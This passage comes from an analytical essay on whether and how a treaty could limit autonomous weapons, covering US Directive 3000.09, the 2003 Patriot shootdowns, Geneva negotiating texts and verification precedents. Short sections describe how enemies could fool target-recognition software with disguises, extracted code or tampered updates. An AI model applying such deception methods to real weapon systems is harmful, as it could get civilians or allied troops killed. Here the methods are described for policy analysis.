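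Both armies still do most of their fighting without the weapon that a treaty would forbid, which suggests that giving it up would not weaken them much today. But nobody knows how useful it will be in three years. Generals in 1915 were similarly unsure how useful gas would be, and they decided to try it.

### An American directive that bans nothing

The United States' published rules for its own autonomous weapons show which dangers its armed forces take seriously. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, sets conditions for such weapons. Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon office for emerging capabilities, told reporters that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon system, according to Breaking Defense.

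Most new US autonomous weapons have to pass two reviews by senior officials, one before formal development and one before troops receive them. The reviewers check that the weapon will finish its attack within the area and time its commander intended, and that it will break off or ask an operator what to do if it can't. They also look for realistic tests, protection against tampering and a legal review. If there is an urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the whole procedure.

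The directive requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander could exercise that judgement when ordering the launch, long before the weapon finds anything to attack, because the 2023 text defines an autonomous weapon as one that needs no further intervention by an operator after activation. The text does not use the phrase "in the loop", although a Pentagon official told the news site NOTUS, for its article *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator has always been "in the loop".

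Outsiders can't tell how strict the Pentagon's reviews of autonomous weapons are. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that Pentagon officials repeatedly refused to discuss which weapons had gone through them. Congress has since enacted a provision on notification of waivers from these reviews, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

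The rules may also change soon. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline was 3 September, but no new version appears to have been made public by early December, so the 2023 text is the best available guide to American policy.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

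Armies want weapons that don't kill their own side. The Patriot, an American air-defence system, killed friendly forces twice within two weeks during the invasion of Iraq. Its radar tracks objects in the air and its software classifies them. In one mode a soldier has to approve each launch, and in another the system fires by itself.

On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both men on board. The software had classified the descending aircraft as a missile aimed at the battery's radar, and the transponder that should have identified the Tornado as friendly was not working. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and fired in what they believed was self-defence.

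The next day an American F-16 pilot got a warning that a radar had locked on to the plane. The pilot fired a missile at the radar, which belonged to another Patriot battery. Nobody was hurt, but American pilots now had reason to fear their own air defences.

On 2 April the system killed a US Navy pilot, Nathan White, in an F/A-18 near Karbala. Computers had shown the crew a ballistic missile that did not exist. In Paul Scharre's account, an officer ordered the launchers readied but gave no order to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it launched as soon as it could.

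The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance afterwards. Coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties in airspace that some 60 Patriot units were watching, so the system had millions of chances to mistake a friend for an enemy. Even at an error rate of one in a million, it would probably have killed somebody. The board recommended giving operators more control over the system.

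It did not recommend scrapping the Patriot. The batteries had also engaged the Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and those missiles might otherwise have killed far more people than the errors did. American forces kept the system, and Ukraine now relies on it. The 2023 directive exempts supervised weapons from senior review if they defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks by missiles and other equipment. The Patriot, the system that killed the three airmen, would probably qualify when guarding an air base.

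Human supervision is a weak safeguard if the supervisor has only a minute to decide and trusts the machine. A soldier approved the shot at the Tornado. John Hawley, an army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for decades, has argued that people are bad at watching an automatic system for hours and then taking over in an emergency. On that view, a human operator is not enough to prevent a repeat, and an army also has to change how it trains crews and what it shows them on the screen.

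Soldiers are wary of these weapons too. When Jai Galliott and Austin Wyatt surveyed officer cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy in 2019, most were unwilling to deploy alongside fully autonomous weapons. But cadets don't decide what an army buys, and the survey predates the war that made small attack drones important. Cadets who refuse to serve next to a weapon that might mistake them for the enemy may also still want a better version of it.

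### Conditions that nobody tested

Target-recognition software learns from examples, and it can fail badly on something unlike them. Scharre describes an exercise in which engineers from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA spent six days training a robot to detect approaching marines. On the seventh day, eight marines tried to reach it unnoticed. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and another dressed as a fir tree. All eight succeeded because the software had learned what walking people look like, and none of them walked normally.

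An enemy will look for tricks like this, so the directive calls for tests against opponents who adapt, and for software that engineers can quickly reprogramme when it goes wrong. The Pentagon also expects and accepts some mistakes. The directive states that reducing failures to an acceptable level does not mean pursuing the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets".

A defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June 2026 would make the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for checking that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions. However, Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The quality of the tests will depend partly on the staff who remain. The bill would also create a register of failures and near misses, which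 would be useful because a weapon that nearly hits the wrong target leaves no wreckage to investigate.

Commanders have good reason to reject a drone that can't find tanks or that attacks their own trucks, but less reason to worry about one that occasionally mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, because the people on the bus aren't their own people. So supporters of a ban don't trust military testing to protect civilians. They have a point, because an army that tests only for its own purposes will stop improving a weapon once it is good enough for those purposes.

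### Capture, hacking and deception

An army loses many of its drones over enemy territory, and each one may carry its target-recognition software. An enemy who extracts the software can test disguises and decoys on it until one works. Every drone running the same version will then make the same mistake, whereas the mistakes of human pilots vary.

Hacking is less clearly an argument against autonomy. A remotely operated drone depends on a link that an enemy can intercept, and in 2009 American forces found that Iraqi militants had been recording video from Predator drones with cheap commercial software. An autonomous drone can fly in radio silence, which gives an enemy less to attack once it is in the air. But an enemy could still attack the factory or the computers that load updates. Tampering with a single update could affect thousands of weapons, and without a link nobody could recall them.

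In a letter to the defence secretary, US senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that an enemy might deceive an American autonomous weapon into killing civilians or allied soldiers in a country that hosts American forces. The enemy's aim would be to get the host government to close its bases or airspace to those forces. Gallego worried that a hurried revision of the directive would make such manipulation easier, and asked how the Pentagon would prevent it. His concern gives the US a military reason to protect foreign civilians, but he asked for slower fielding and better safeguards rather than a ban.

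### Escalation between two automated forces

Two automated systems can produce a result that neither owner wanted, even if both work as designed. In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon used software to price a textbook about flies. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the other seller's, to be slightly cheaper. The other set its price at about 1.27 times the first seller's. Each round of updates multiplied the prices by roughly 1.27, and before anyone noticed, the book cost more than $23 million.

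Suppose two navies send armed autonomous boats to patrol the same strait. One navy programs its boats to answer a warning shot with one that lands closer, while the other programs its boats to treat any shot within a certain distance as an attack. Both rules may look reasonable to the people who wrote them, but together they could start a battle before an officer on either side can intervene. Something similar happened in a wargame that the RAND Corporation published in 2020, in which the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. One game isn't enough to show how likely this is in a real crisis.

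This danger differs from the previous ones because an army can't remove it by testing its own weapons more carefully. It would have to test them against the enemy's software, which the enemy won't share. An army could keep its autonomous weapons away from the other side's forces or require human approval for the first shot, but both precautions work better if the other side takes them too. Armies therefore have a reason to want some agreement, though not necessarily a ban. Rules about where autonomous weapons may patrol in peacetime could remove much of the risk.

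American legislators have proposed an outright ban on autonomy only for nuclear weapons. The Senate committee's bill would forbid using autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate one. A mistake could be irreparable, and the military loses little by keeping a human in charge of a decision it has always reserved for humans.

### Cheap weapons for weaker states and armed groups

In June 2025 Ukraine's security service hid 117 small drones in lorries, drove them close to Russian air bases, and attacked the bombers parked there. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials put the number at about 20. The drones cost at most a few thousand dollars each, and Russia can hardly replace the aircraft they damaged.

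Pilots flew those drones remotely, and software helped control some of them when the link failed. Cheap drones are therefore already weakening expensive forces, and a ban on autonomous weapons would not stop that. Autonomy would allow larger attacks. An armed group with a thousand drones still needs people to fly them, and good pilots take time to train. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that autonomous weapons could become weapons of mass destruction, because the number of victims would depend on how many weapons a group can buy rather than how many people it can recruit.

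Of all the dangers, the risk that armed groups will acquire autonomous weapons is most like the one that helped persuade Nixon to give up germ weapons. More testing doesn't reduce this risk, because a reliable weapon is more dangerous in an armed group's hands than an unreliable one.

It is less clear that a treaty would help, because armed groups don't sign treaties and much of the necessary software has civilian uses. But the best-equipped groups get many of their weapons from governments, as the Houthis in Yemen do from Iran. If governments stopped making ready-to-use autonomous weapons, or at least stopped supplying them to armed groups, those groups would have to build their own, which would probably be fewer and worse. Governments have done roughly this with shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles, keeping their own but agreeing to tighter controls on who else gets them.

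### Who could afford to give them up

The major powers arguably should want a ban. The United States has invested more than anyone in aircraft carriers, fighter jets and highly trained crews, so it has the most to lose from a weapon that lets a poor opponent destroy them cheaply. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, drew the opposite conclusion in September 2026 when he announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command. He compared cheap drones to the longbows with which an outnumbered English army defeated armoured French knights at Agincourt in 1415, although France went on to win the war (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

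Another weakness of the comparison is that English archers practised from boyhood, which made the longbow hard for other countries to copy, while nothing similar protects a lead in cheap drones. The United States also owns most of today's expensive armour.

Nevertheless, the American government is behaving as if it expects to win this race. According to the memo that Vincent obtained, the new command should begin operating by October 2027, and its mission includes "winning the cost exchange". Its likely forerunner, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, started in late 2025 with $225 million, and the Pentagon requested about $54 billion for it for 2027. In early 2026 the Pentagon also put heavy pressure on the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop contract terms against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. Liang reports that even the Senate committee that wants stricter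 supervision urged the military to "maximize uses" of the technology.

The analogy with germ weapons fails here because autonomous weapons, unlike germs, promise to be useful every day of an ordinary war. A threat of nuclear retaliation might deter a germ attack, but it would not be credible against a swarm of small drones. The argument based on proliferation is sound but incomplete, and it has not yet persuaded the government with the most reason to accept it.

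On the other reading, weapons that replace soldiers are worth more to countries that fear invasion and are short of troops, such as Ukraine, Taiwan and the Baltic states, than to the larger neighbours whose armies they can't match. These countries could also lose their independence if a neighbour cheated on a treaty. Campaigns against killer robots are unlikely to outweigh these concerns.

This argument is strong for a government deciding alone, but it doesn't show that defenders gain when both sides have the weapons. An invader can use them too, and may keep public support for a war more easily if it loses machines instead of soldiers. Russia, with the larger economy, can also build many of them. A defender might well be safer if neither side had autonomous weapons, yet still be right to build them as long as it can't tell whether the other side has stopped building its own.

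Even a narrower treaty might weaken such a country's defence. Many supporters of new rules would start by forbidding autonomous weapons that attack people, and allow those that attack vehicles or missiles. But Russian infantry in Ukraine now often advances in groups of two or three, on foot or on motorcycles, through ground that Ukrainian soldiers can't patrol without heavy losses. A defender with too few soldiers would want its drones to find those small groups.

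## Deciding exactly what to forbid

How much a country would lose by joining a treaty depends on what the treaty forbids. A ban on all armed drones would cripple Ukraine's army, while a ban on weapons whose effects nobody can predict might hardly weaken it. The wording also affects whether armies keep following the rule during a war. Soldiers have to recognise a breach, usually quickly and from a distance, and they have to believe that the enemy would recognise it too.

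In the 1960s, the economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies can tacitly agree to use no poison gas more easily than they can agree to use only some. If they allow some, they have to settle how much, where and against whom, and they can hardly negotiate in the middle of a war. Scharre and Lamberth cite gas and blinding lasers as cases where the rule was clear enough for both sides to converge on, and warn that an ambiguous rule can lead to widespread use of the weapon.

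### Why the ban on blinding lasers has held

Armies use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, but a strong enough beam can destroy the retina of anyone looking towards it. By 1995 the Chinese company Norinco was marketing a portable laser for injuring enemy soldiers' eyes, and the US Army was developing a rifle-mounted laser that could have done the same. That October the CCW's parties adopted a protocol against such weapons.

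The protocol forbids the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, even if blinding is only one of the weapon's functions in combat. It protects the naked eye and the eye behind ordinary glasses. It defines blindness as an incurable loss of sight so severe that a person using both eyes can't make out at 20 feet what a healthy eye sees at 200. Parties also promise not to transfer these weapons to anyone.

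The protocol still allows armies to keep rangefinders, bomb-guidance lasers, lasers that burn out cameras or shoot down drones, and "dazzlers" that blind people for a few seconds. Accidentally blinding a soldier with a rangefinder doesn't break the rule, although armies must take feasible precautions against it. The protocol also doesn't forbid making or storing blinding lasers.

Armies could therefore accept the protocol without giving up any laser they relied on. A soldier who can see an enemy well enough to aim a laser can usually shoot instead. Commanders also had reason to fear the weapon, since an enemy could use a cheap device to blind a pilot and end his career in an instant. A month before the conference agreed on the protocol, the Pentagon adopted its own policy against lasers designed to blind.

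In the 28 years since the protocol came into force, no army has made a practice of blinding people with lasers. Some incidents have come close to what the protocol forbids. In 2018 the United States complained that lasers from a Chinese base in Djibouti had slightly injured the eyes of two American airmen, and in 2023 the Philippines accused the Chinese coast guard of temporarily blinding sailors. China disputed both accounts. Neither incident would clearly have broken the protocol, because neither involved permanent blindness.

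The ban on blinding lasers is less simple than "no gas" because it depends on what a weapon's designers intended. It probably holds mainly because so few armies want to break it, whereas the interwar rules on submarines and bombing had to restrain weapons that armed forces badly wanted.

### How the submarine rule failed

The 1936 London Protocol's demand that submarines get a merchant ship's people to safety before sinking it was quite clear on paper. Lifeboats didn't count unless the weather was calm enough and land or another ship was near. The only exceptions were for a ship that persistently refused to stop or actively resisted. A cruiser could follow these rules without much trouble, but a submarine ran into a problem at every step:

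1. It had to surface to order the ship to stop. On the surface it was slow and fragile, and one hit from a modest gun could sink it or leave it unable to dive.
2. The merchant ship might well have such a gun, because Britain was arming its merchant fleet. British ships also had instructions to radio the position of any submarine they saw, which could bring aircraft and destroyers.
3. If the ship did stop, the submarine had no room for the people on board. A typical German submarine had a crew of about 45, while the liner sunk on the first day of Britain's war carried more than 1,400 people.
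4. If the ship was sailing in a convoy, warships were already close by, so surfacing was close to suicide.

Germany loosened its orders in stages. From late September 1939 its submarines could sink ships that used their radios when ordered to stop, and in October they could attack armed merchant ships without warning. In August 1940 Germany declared a blockade zone around Britain in which it would sink almost any ship on sight. The early steps had some basis in the rule's exceptions, because a ship that radios for destroyers is arguably resisting. Britain replied that its ships were only defending themselves, so each government could believe the other had broken the rule first.

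In September 1942 a German submarine sank the troopship *Laconia* off West Africa, and the submarine's commander discovered that about 1,800 Italian prisoners had been on board. He took survivors onto his deck, towed lifeboats and broadcast in English that he would not attack any ship that came to help. An American bomber attacked the submarine even though it was displaying a Red Cross flag. Admiral Karl Dönitz, the head of the German submarine fleet, then forbade his crews to rescue anyone. After the war the Nuremberg judges found that Dönitz had violated the protocol but did not base his sentence on this, because Britain and the United States had also sunk ships without warning.

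### How the limits on bombing cities failed

In 1923 a commission of lawyers at The Hague drafted rules for air war. The rules allowed aircraft to bomb military objectives such as troops, depots and arms factories, but not to bomb to terrorise civilians. Near the front, aircraft could attack a town if it held enough troops to justify the danger to its inhabitants. Governments never adopted the draft. On 1 September 1939 President Franklin Roosevelt asked the warring countries not to bomb civilians or unfortified cities, and Britain, France and Germany agreed, provided that their enemies did the same.

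German aircraft bombed Warsaw that month. Germany could argue that Warsaw was not an open town because the Polish army was defending it. Britain at first bombed only warships and dropped leaflets over Germany. In December German fighters shot down 12 of 22 British bombers on one daylight mission, and the British increasingly flew at night, when crews could hardly find a town, let alone a factory.

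In May 1940 German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam while the city's surrender was being negotiated. The next day Britain allowed its bombers to attack oil plants and railways in the Ruhr, one of the most densely populated parts of Germany. On the night of 24 August German crews hit central London, apparently by mistake. The British bombed Berlin the following night, and in September Germany began bombing London systematically. A 1941 British study of aerial photographs found that only a third of the crews who reported attacking their target had come within five miles of it. In February 1942 the government told Bomber Command to aim at the morale of German civilians, particularly industrial workers.

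The bombing rules depended on circumstances that people on the ground couldn't see. Londoners in August 1940 couldn't know that the bomber crews above them had lost their way. Scharre and Lamberth note that states showed restraint at first but abandoned it once the practical difficulties of fighting under the rules became clear.

The British and German air forces also had gas bombs in store but never dropped them on each other's cities. The bombing rules failed between the same governments in the same war, so the contrast is good evidence for simple prohibitions. It is not conclusive, because generals also expected gas to be less effective than explosives and fire. But a rule that allowed gas only against military objectives would very likely have failed in the same way.

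### Four possible lines for autonomous weapons

A treaty could define what it forbids in at least four ways. The ratings below are rough judgements of how the four compare.

| What the treaty forbids | Clarity | Military cost | Visibility from outside | Risk of being overtaken by technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All armed uncrewed vehicles | High | Very high | High for large aircraft, lower for converted hobby drones | Low |
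| Any attack without human control | Medium, depending on what counts as control | Medium if missile defence is exempt | Very low | Low for the wording, higher for what it achieves |
| Weapons that target people | Fairly high | Low for many armies, high for a defender short of infantry | Low before an attack, better after one | Low |
| Weapons whose effects nobody can predict or explain | Low | Low | Very low | High |

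A treaty could forbid **all armed uncrewed vehicles**. A satellite can photograph a large aircraft with missiles and no cockpit, and any soldier could recognise a breach. Drafters would have to decide whether a cruise missile counts, but they could settle that with a list. The drawback is that armies would lose their remotely operated armed drones, which most supporters of a treaty don't want to ban.

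A ban on **any attack without human control** would come closest to addressing what worries people about autonomous weapons. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has recommended banning systems that function without human control or oversight and can't comply with the laws of war, according to *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). But oversight is different from control, since a sailor watching a Phalanx defensive gun oversees it without choosing its targets. Netherlands and You's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a Dutch government account of the Geneva talks, lists existing defensive systems among the controversial points.

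**Weapons that target people.** A tank is a military object whatever its crew is doing, but a soldier who raises both hands in surrender or is too badly wounded to fight is no longer a lawful target. Software may not detect the change. In *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the Geneva group, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots argued that developers can reduce social biases in software but never eliminate them, so a ban on targeting people is the way to prevent biased automated killing.

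Landmines are a precedent, since they fit the group's description of an autonomous weapon, as the British organisation Article 36 pointed out in its *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024). The 1997 treaty's line between mines meant for people and those meant for vehicles has mostly worked, though members still argue about anti-vehicle mines with fuses so sensitive that a person walking past can trigger them.

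**Weapons whose effects nobody can predict or explain.** Few commanders want such a weapon, so armies could accept this ban easily. But it would be hard to apply, because every weapon is somewhat unpredictable and a treaty would have to define how much unpredictability to allow. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, explains that older defensive guns are less of a problem because they look for simple things such as projectiles in the sky, and their operators are on the spot and can tell what might set them off. Newer weapons move around, use more complex recognition software and may cooperate in swarms. Stop Killer Robots warned that simulations can indicate how simpler systems will behave but can't reliably test the complex ones. An army could still present extensive test results and declare its weapon predictable, and outsiders would struggle to show otherwise.

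### One drone under all four lines

Suppose an officer approves attacks on military vehicles for the next half-hour in a three-by-four-kilometre area behind the enemy's front, then launches a drone. Jamming cuts the drone's communications link on the way. Its software finds three trucks, picks the middle one, which no human has seen, and dives at it.

A ban on armed uncrewed vehicles forbids this drone, and nobody has to examine its software to know that.

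Under a ban on attacks without human control, whether this attack is legal depends on what counts as control. If a person has to choose each target, the attack is illegal, because the officer only chose a rectangle on a map, not the truck. If limiting the place, time and type of target is enough, the attack is legal. Two governments could sign the ban in good faith and disagree from the start about whether it allows this attack.

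A ban on weapons that target people permits an attack by a weapon whose software searches for vehicles, even though the driver will probably die. It is less clear whether the ban permits such a weapon to target motorcycles, since a picture of a motorcycle in use is largely a picture of its rider. Drafters would have to settle such cases in advance.

A ban on unpredictable weapons might permit a drone attack one day and forbid it the next. The officer can foresee fairly well what the drone will hit on abandoned farmland where only armies drive, but not once refugees start using the road in lorries. The same drone would be legal or illegal depending on who is in the area, which makes this rule look uncomfortably like the limits on bombing cities.

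So only the ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles clearly forbids the drone, and armies are least likely to accept that ban. To forbid the drone but still allow remotely operated ones, drafters need the strict version of human control, which requires a person to choose the particular object to attack. Terminal guidance would stay legal, so armies would mainly lose the ability to attack moving targets beyond the range of a reliable communications link.

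### What the Geneva text contains

Any treaty negotiation would probably start from the September 2026 report of the expert group (the GGE on LAWS), though the report isn't itself a treaty. The group wrote a series of drafts before it, and went into its March session with the December 2025 version.

The spring draft defined an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components. In the September text, the components only have to be "operating together", and the system must be able to engage a target in a way that causes loss of life.

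The chair told delegates that the new wording meant much the same as the old phrase, "functionally integrated". Aurel Sari doubts this in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The old wording excluded a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without that data. Under the new wording, Sari argues, a sensor or computer might count as part of an autonomous weapon merely because it could feed information to one. States might then have to review the legality of equipment that nobody thinks of as a weapon. Israel's delegate, by contrast, welcomed similar wording because "functionally integrated" had been ambiguous and potentially too broad, according to a United Nations transcript. If a lawyer and a government disagree about which wording is broader, the definition isn't yet clear enough for two armies to recognise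 the same limit in war.

**Human judgement and control.** A draft from November 2024 would have prohibited the use of autonomous weapons that operate without suitable human control and judgement, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. By the spring draft this was no longer a prohibition. Human judgement and control was "needed" to keep the weapons within the law, and states "should" ensure it by, for example:

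- limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks;
- preventing the system from significantly changing its own mission, including by learning as it goes;
- making sure that somebody can switch it off in time, or that it can disable itself.

Most of this was still there in the final week, judging by Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement of 1 September that urged the group to attach "human" to both judgement and control. But when the chair presented the adopted report the following week, he spoke of "control and human judgment", according to another transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. In that order, "human" describes only judgment, which matters because a computer can control a weapon too. Türkiye also put on record, in the UN transcript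 of 4 September, that it did not read the text as requiring constant direct human control or creating any new legal standard.

The spring draft forbade the use of autonomous weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, can't distinguish soldiers from civilians, or have effects that nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. Existing law already forbids the use of any weapon with these faults. The draft went a little further and barred states from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that couldn't be used lawfully, except for a few for training and developing countermeasures.

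On 3 September, the chair removed the paragraph on manufacture. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained that some delegations would not accept "shall", which is treaty language, while "should" risked weakening obligations that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal. The chair also softened a requirement that people understand what a weapon can do, arguing that nobody can ensure understanding. The text now requires that it be possible to understand the weapon's use and likely effects.

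*GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reported that several participants asked in January for a ban on weapons that target people. The September text does not include one. The officer's drone would count as autonomous under that text, but the officer could probably use it legally in a small area for a short time. The group has agreed on a description of the weapon without forbidding much that was legal before.

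### The Red Cross's two-part proposal

The ICRC set out its proposal in 2021 and in August 2026 published a working paper on what a binding treaty should contain (ICRC 2026).

The first part of the proposal would ban any autonomous weapon whose effects its users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and any that is designed or used to attack people.

The second part limits all other autonomous weapons. They could attack only objects that are military by their nature, such as tanks. Their users would have to restrict the area, duration and scale of an attack, keep the weapons away from places where civilians are present, and supervise them closely enough to step in and switch them off.

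The officer's drone would fail on at least two of these limits. A truck is a doubtful target because many military trucks look like civilian ones, and nobody could step in once jamming had cut the link. The second failure matters more because the main reason to build such a drone is that it can work without a link. The spring draft in Geneva was more lenient, since it allowed a weapon that could disable itself.

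One advantage of the proposal is that it doesn't rely on a single rule. If the limits on area and supervision broke down in a long war, the ban on attacking people might still hold because it is simpler. The proposal's weakness is that most of its second part depends on circumstances, such as whether civilians were present, and the bombing rules failed on that sort of question. The ban on attacking people would also be hardest on a defender short of infantry, such as Ukraine.

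### Do definitions go stale?

Critics of an early treaty argue that nobody can define a weapon that engineers are still inventing. A definition that is too narrow will miss the next version, and one that is too broad will ban harmless equipment. The history of the 1972 treaty on missile defences supports this argument. The treaty described the systems of its day as interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. In 1985 the Reagan administration argued that this left the United States free to develop and test space-based lasers, and the two superpowers argued for years over what the text meant.

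The usual reply is that a rule need not mention technical features. It can address what people intend a weapon to do, as the blinding-laser protocol does. The protocol specifies no wavelength or power, so it covers future lasers as well as those that existed in 1995. A rule can also address the human role. *Stepping back from the brink* (2021) argues for a legal duty to retain meaningful human control over the use of force, which would apply whether the software matches radar signals against a library or uses a method that doesn't exist yet.

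This answers much of the objection, but each approach has a drawback. Intent is easy to deny, and the Geneva group chose to define autonomous weapons by capability instead. A duty of human control doesn't go out of date, but it means little if the person in charge approves whatever the software proposes. Drafters could prevent this by, for example, requiring a person to look at each target for a minimum time, but then the treaty would again depend on technical details that will go out of date.

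The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention combines a general rule with a list. The rule forbids all toxic chemicals intended for use as weapons, including any that chemists have yet to discover. The list names particular chemicals that states must declare and open to inspection. In 2019, the year after Russian agents used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury, members added the Novichok family to the list. They didn't have to renegotiate the ban, because the general rule already covered these agents. A treaty on autonomous weapons could likewise combine a rule that a person must choose every target with a list of weapon types that members presume to be in breach, which they would update as new types appear.

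## Finding a stage of production that outsiders can see

A list of banned weapon types is little use unless outsiders can find out whether a country is making them. Production is easiest to detect when the weapon needs a large factory, special equipment and a long time to build. Satellites can photograph a large factory, and any of its thousands of workers might talk. A country has no innocent explanation for owning the special equipment. If the weapon takes years to finish, rivals have time to notice a breach and respond before it is ready. Scharre and Lamberth observe that a weapon a state can develop in secret may need a formal inspection system.

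### Distinguishability and integration

Nearly every military technology has some civilian use, so the label "dual use" is little help in judging whether states can control a technology. In 2023, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe proposed two measures that are more precise. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. It depends on what the object looks like, whether the military and civilian versions come from different production lines, how armies deploy it, and how quickly an owner could convert one version into the other. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. The more widely they use it, the more unrelated secrets an inspection would expose.

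When the military and civilian versions of a technology are hard to tell apart (low distinguishability), rivals need more information before they can trust each other. Sharing that information is more dangerous if the technology is also widely used (high integration). An inspector who visits a drone factory to look for armed models will also see how the company makes its batteries and which buildings to bomb in a war. This transparency-security trade-off is worst when a technology has both low distinguishability and high integration.

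| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Best prospects (2 cases, including long-range missiles since 1970) | Agreements possible if states rely on intelligence or tightly restricted inspections (16 cases, including warships and tanks) |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Agreements possible with intrusive inspections (6 cases, including nuclear technology) | "Dead zone" (5 cases: cyber weapons, drones since 2006, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953, space technology since 1970) |

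Vaynman and Volpe tried to cover every technology that states have used to arm themselves in the modern era. They listed 24 and checked the list against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. They left out manufacturing methods and components such as processors. Some technologies changed category over time, so the 24 produced 29 cases. They rated every case as high or low on each measure, then looked at how negotiations had gone and what had obstructed them.

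The history of long-range rockets suggests that arms limits can be easier to agree on when outsiders can tell military technology from civilian. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its missiles and its space programme, so the Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in underground silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch pads. The Americans stopped demanding inspections, and in 1972 the two governments agreed on limits that each could check by satellite. Relations between them had also improved by then, and so had the satellites, so the change in the rockets doesn't fully explain the agreement.

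The study has weaknesses. Vaynman and Volpe themselves graded the technologies, knowing how the negotiations had ended. The dead zone contains only five cases, and one of them is motor vehicles, which few governments have had much reason to limit. The dead zone also contains an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, although they count its lack of verification in their favour. The results still help show what kind of obstacle to expect.

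Vaynman and Volpe place drones in the dead zone from 2006. Earlier drones were rare and recognizably military. Since then, farmers, film crews and police forces have bought drones that look much like the ones armies use. Vaynman and Volpe's measure covers only the distinction between military and civilian, so it leaves out the further problem of telling an autonomous drone from a remotely operated one.

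### Battleships on open slipways

The Washington treaty of 1922 allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). Japan was allowed 315,000 tons, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The five governments had to tell one another when they started a replacement ship and how big it would be, but they admitted no inspectors. They relied on naval attachés, spies and newspapers.

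Britain started the battleships *Nelson* and *Rodney* in December 1922 and finished them in 1927. It built their hulls on slipways beside the Tyne and the Mersey, where anybody could watch. Merchant ships don't need armour a foot thick, and only a handful of works in the world could make it. Those works shrank while orders were scarce. When Britain rearmed in the late 1930s, it had so little capacity left that it ordered armour plate from Czechoslovakia. A country that wanted to cheat on a large scale would have had to rebuild part of its heavy industry first.

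Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the limits on capital ships were the most successful interwar arms agreements because states could verify them through espionage. Wider limits on arms would have required inspections, which France insisted on because it didn't trust Germany, and which Britain resisted for fear of exposing its own weaknesses.

Spies were better at counting ships than at estimating their weight. Italy declared its battleship *Littorio*, begun in 1934, at 35,000 tons, but the finished ship was about 5,000 tons heavier. In 1937 Japan, no longer bound by the treaty, began building the *Yamato* behind huge screens of matting. American intelligence knew that Japan was building a big battleship but badly underestimated its size and its guns. Outsiders were very unlikely to miss a whole battleship, even if they could be wrong about its weight by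 several thousand tons. A treaty limit only has to be checkable to the accuracy that matters in a war.

### Chemical plants and their lists

A factory that makes nerve agents can look much like one that makes pesticides, so photographs are not enough to tell them apart. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, therefore tracks particular chemicals as well as buildings. It sorts the chemicals into three lists, called schedules, according to how dangerous they are and how much of them peaceful industry needs.

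Schedule 1 covers chemicals with almost no civilian use, such as sarin and mustard gas. A member state may keep no more than one tonne of them in total, for purposes such as medical research and testing gas masks. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that industry uses in modest amounts. One is an ingredient in some inks and can also be used to make mustard gas. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which killed many soldiers in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. A plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical a year must appear in its government's annual declaration, and one that makes more than 200 tonnes must accept inspectors.

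The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. In a normal year they visit about 240 of the roughly 5,000 industrial sites open to inspection. That averages about one visit per site every 20 years, but they go to the riskiest plants much more often. They also verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons that members had declared. The United States was the last to finish, in July 2023.

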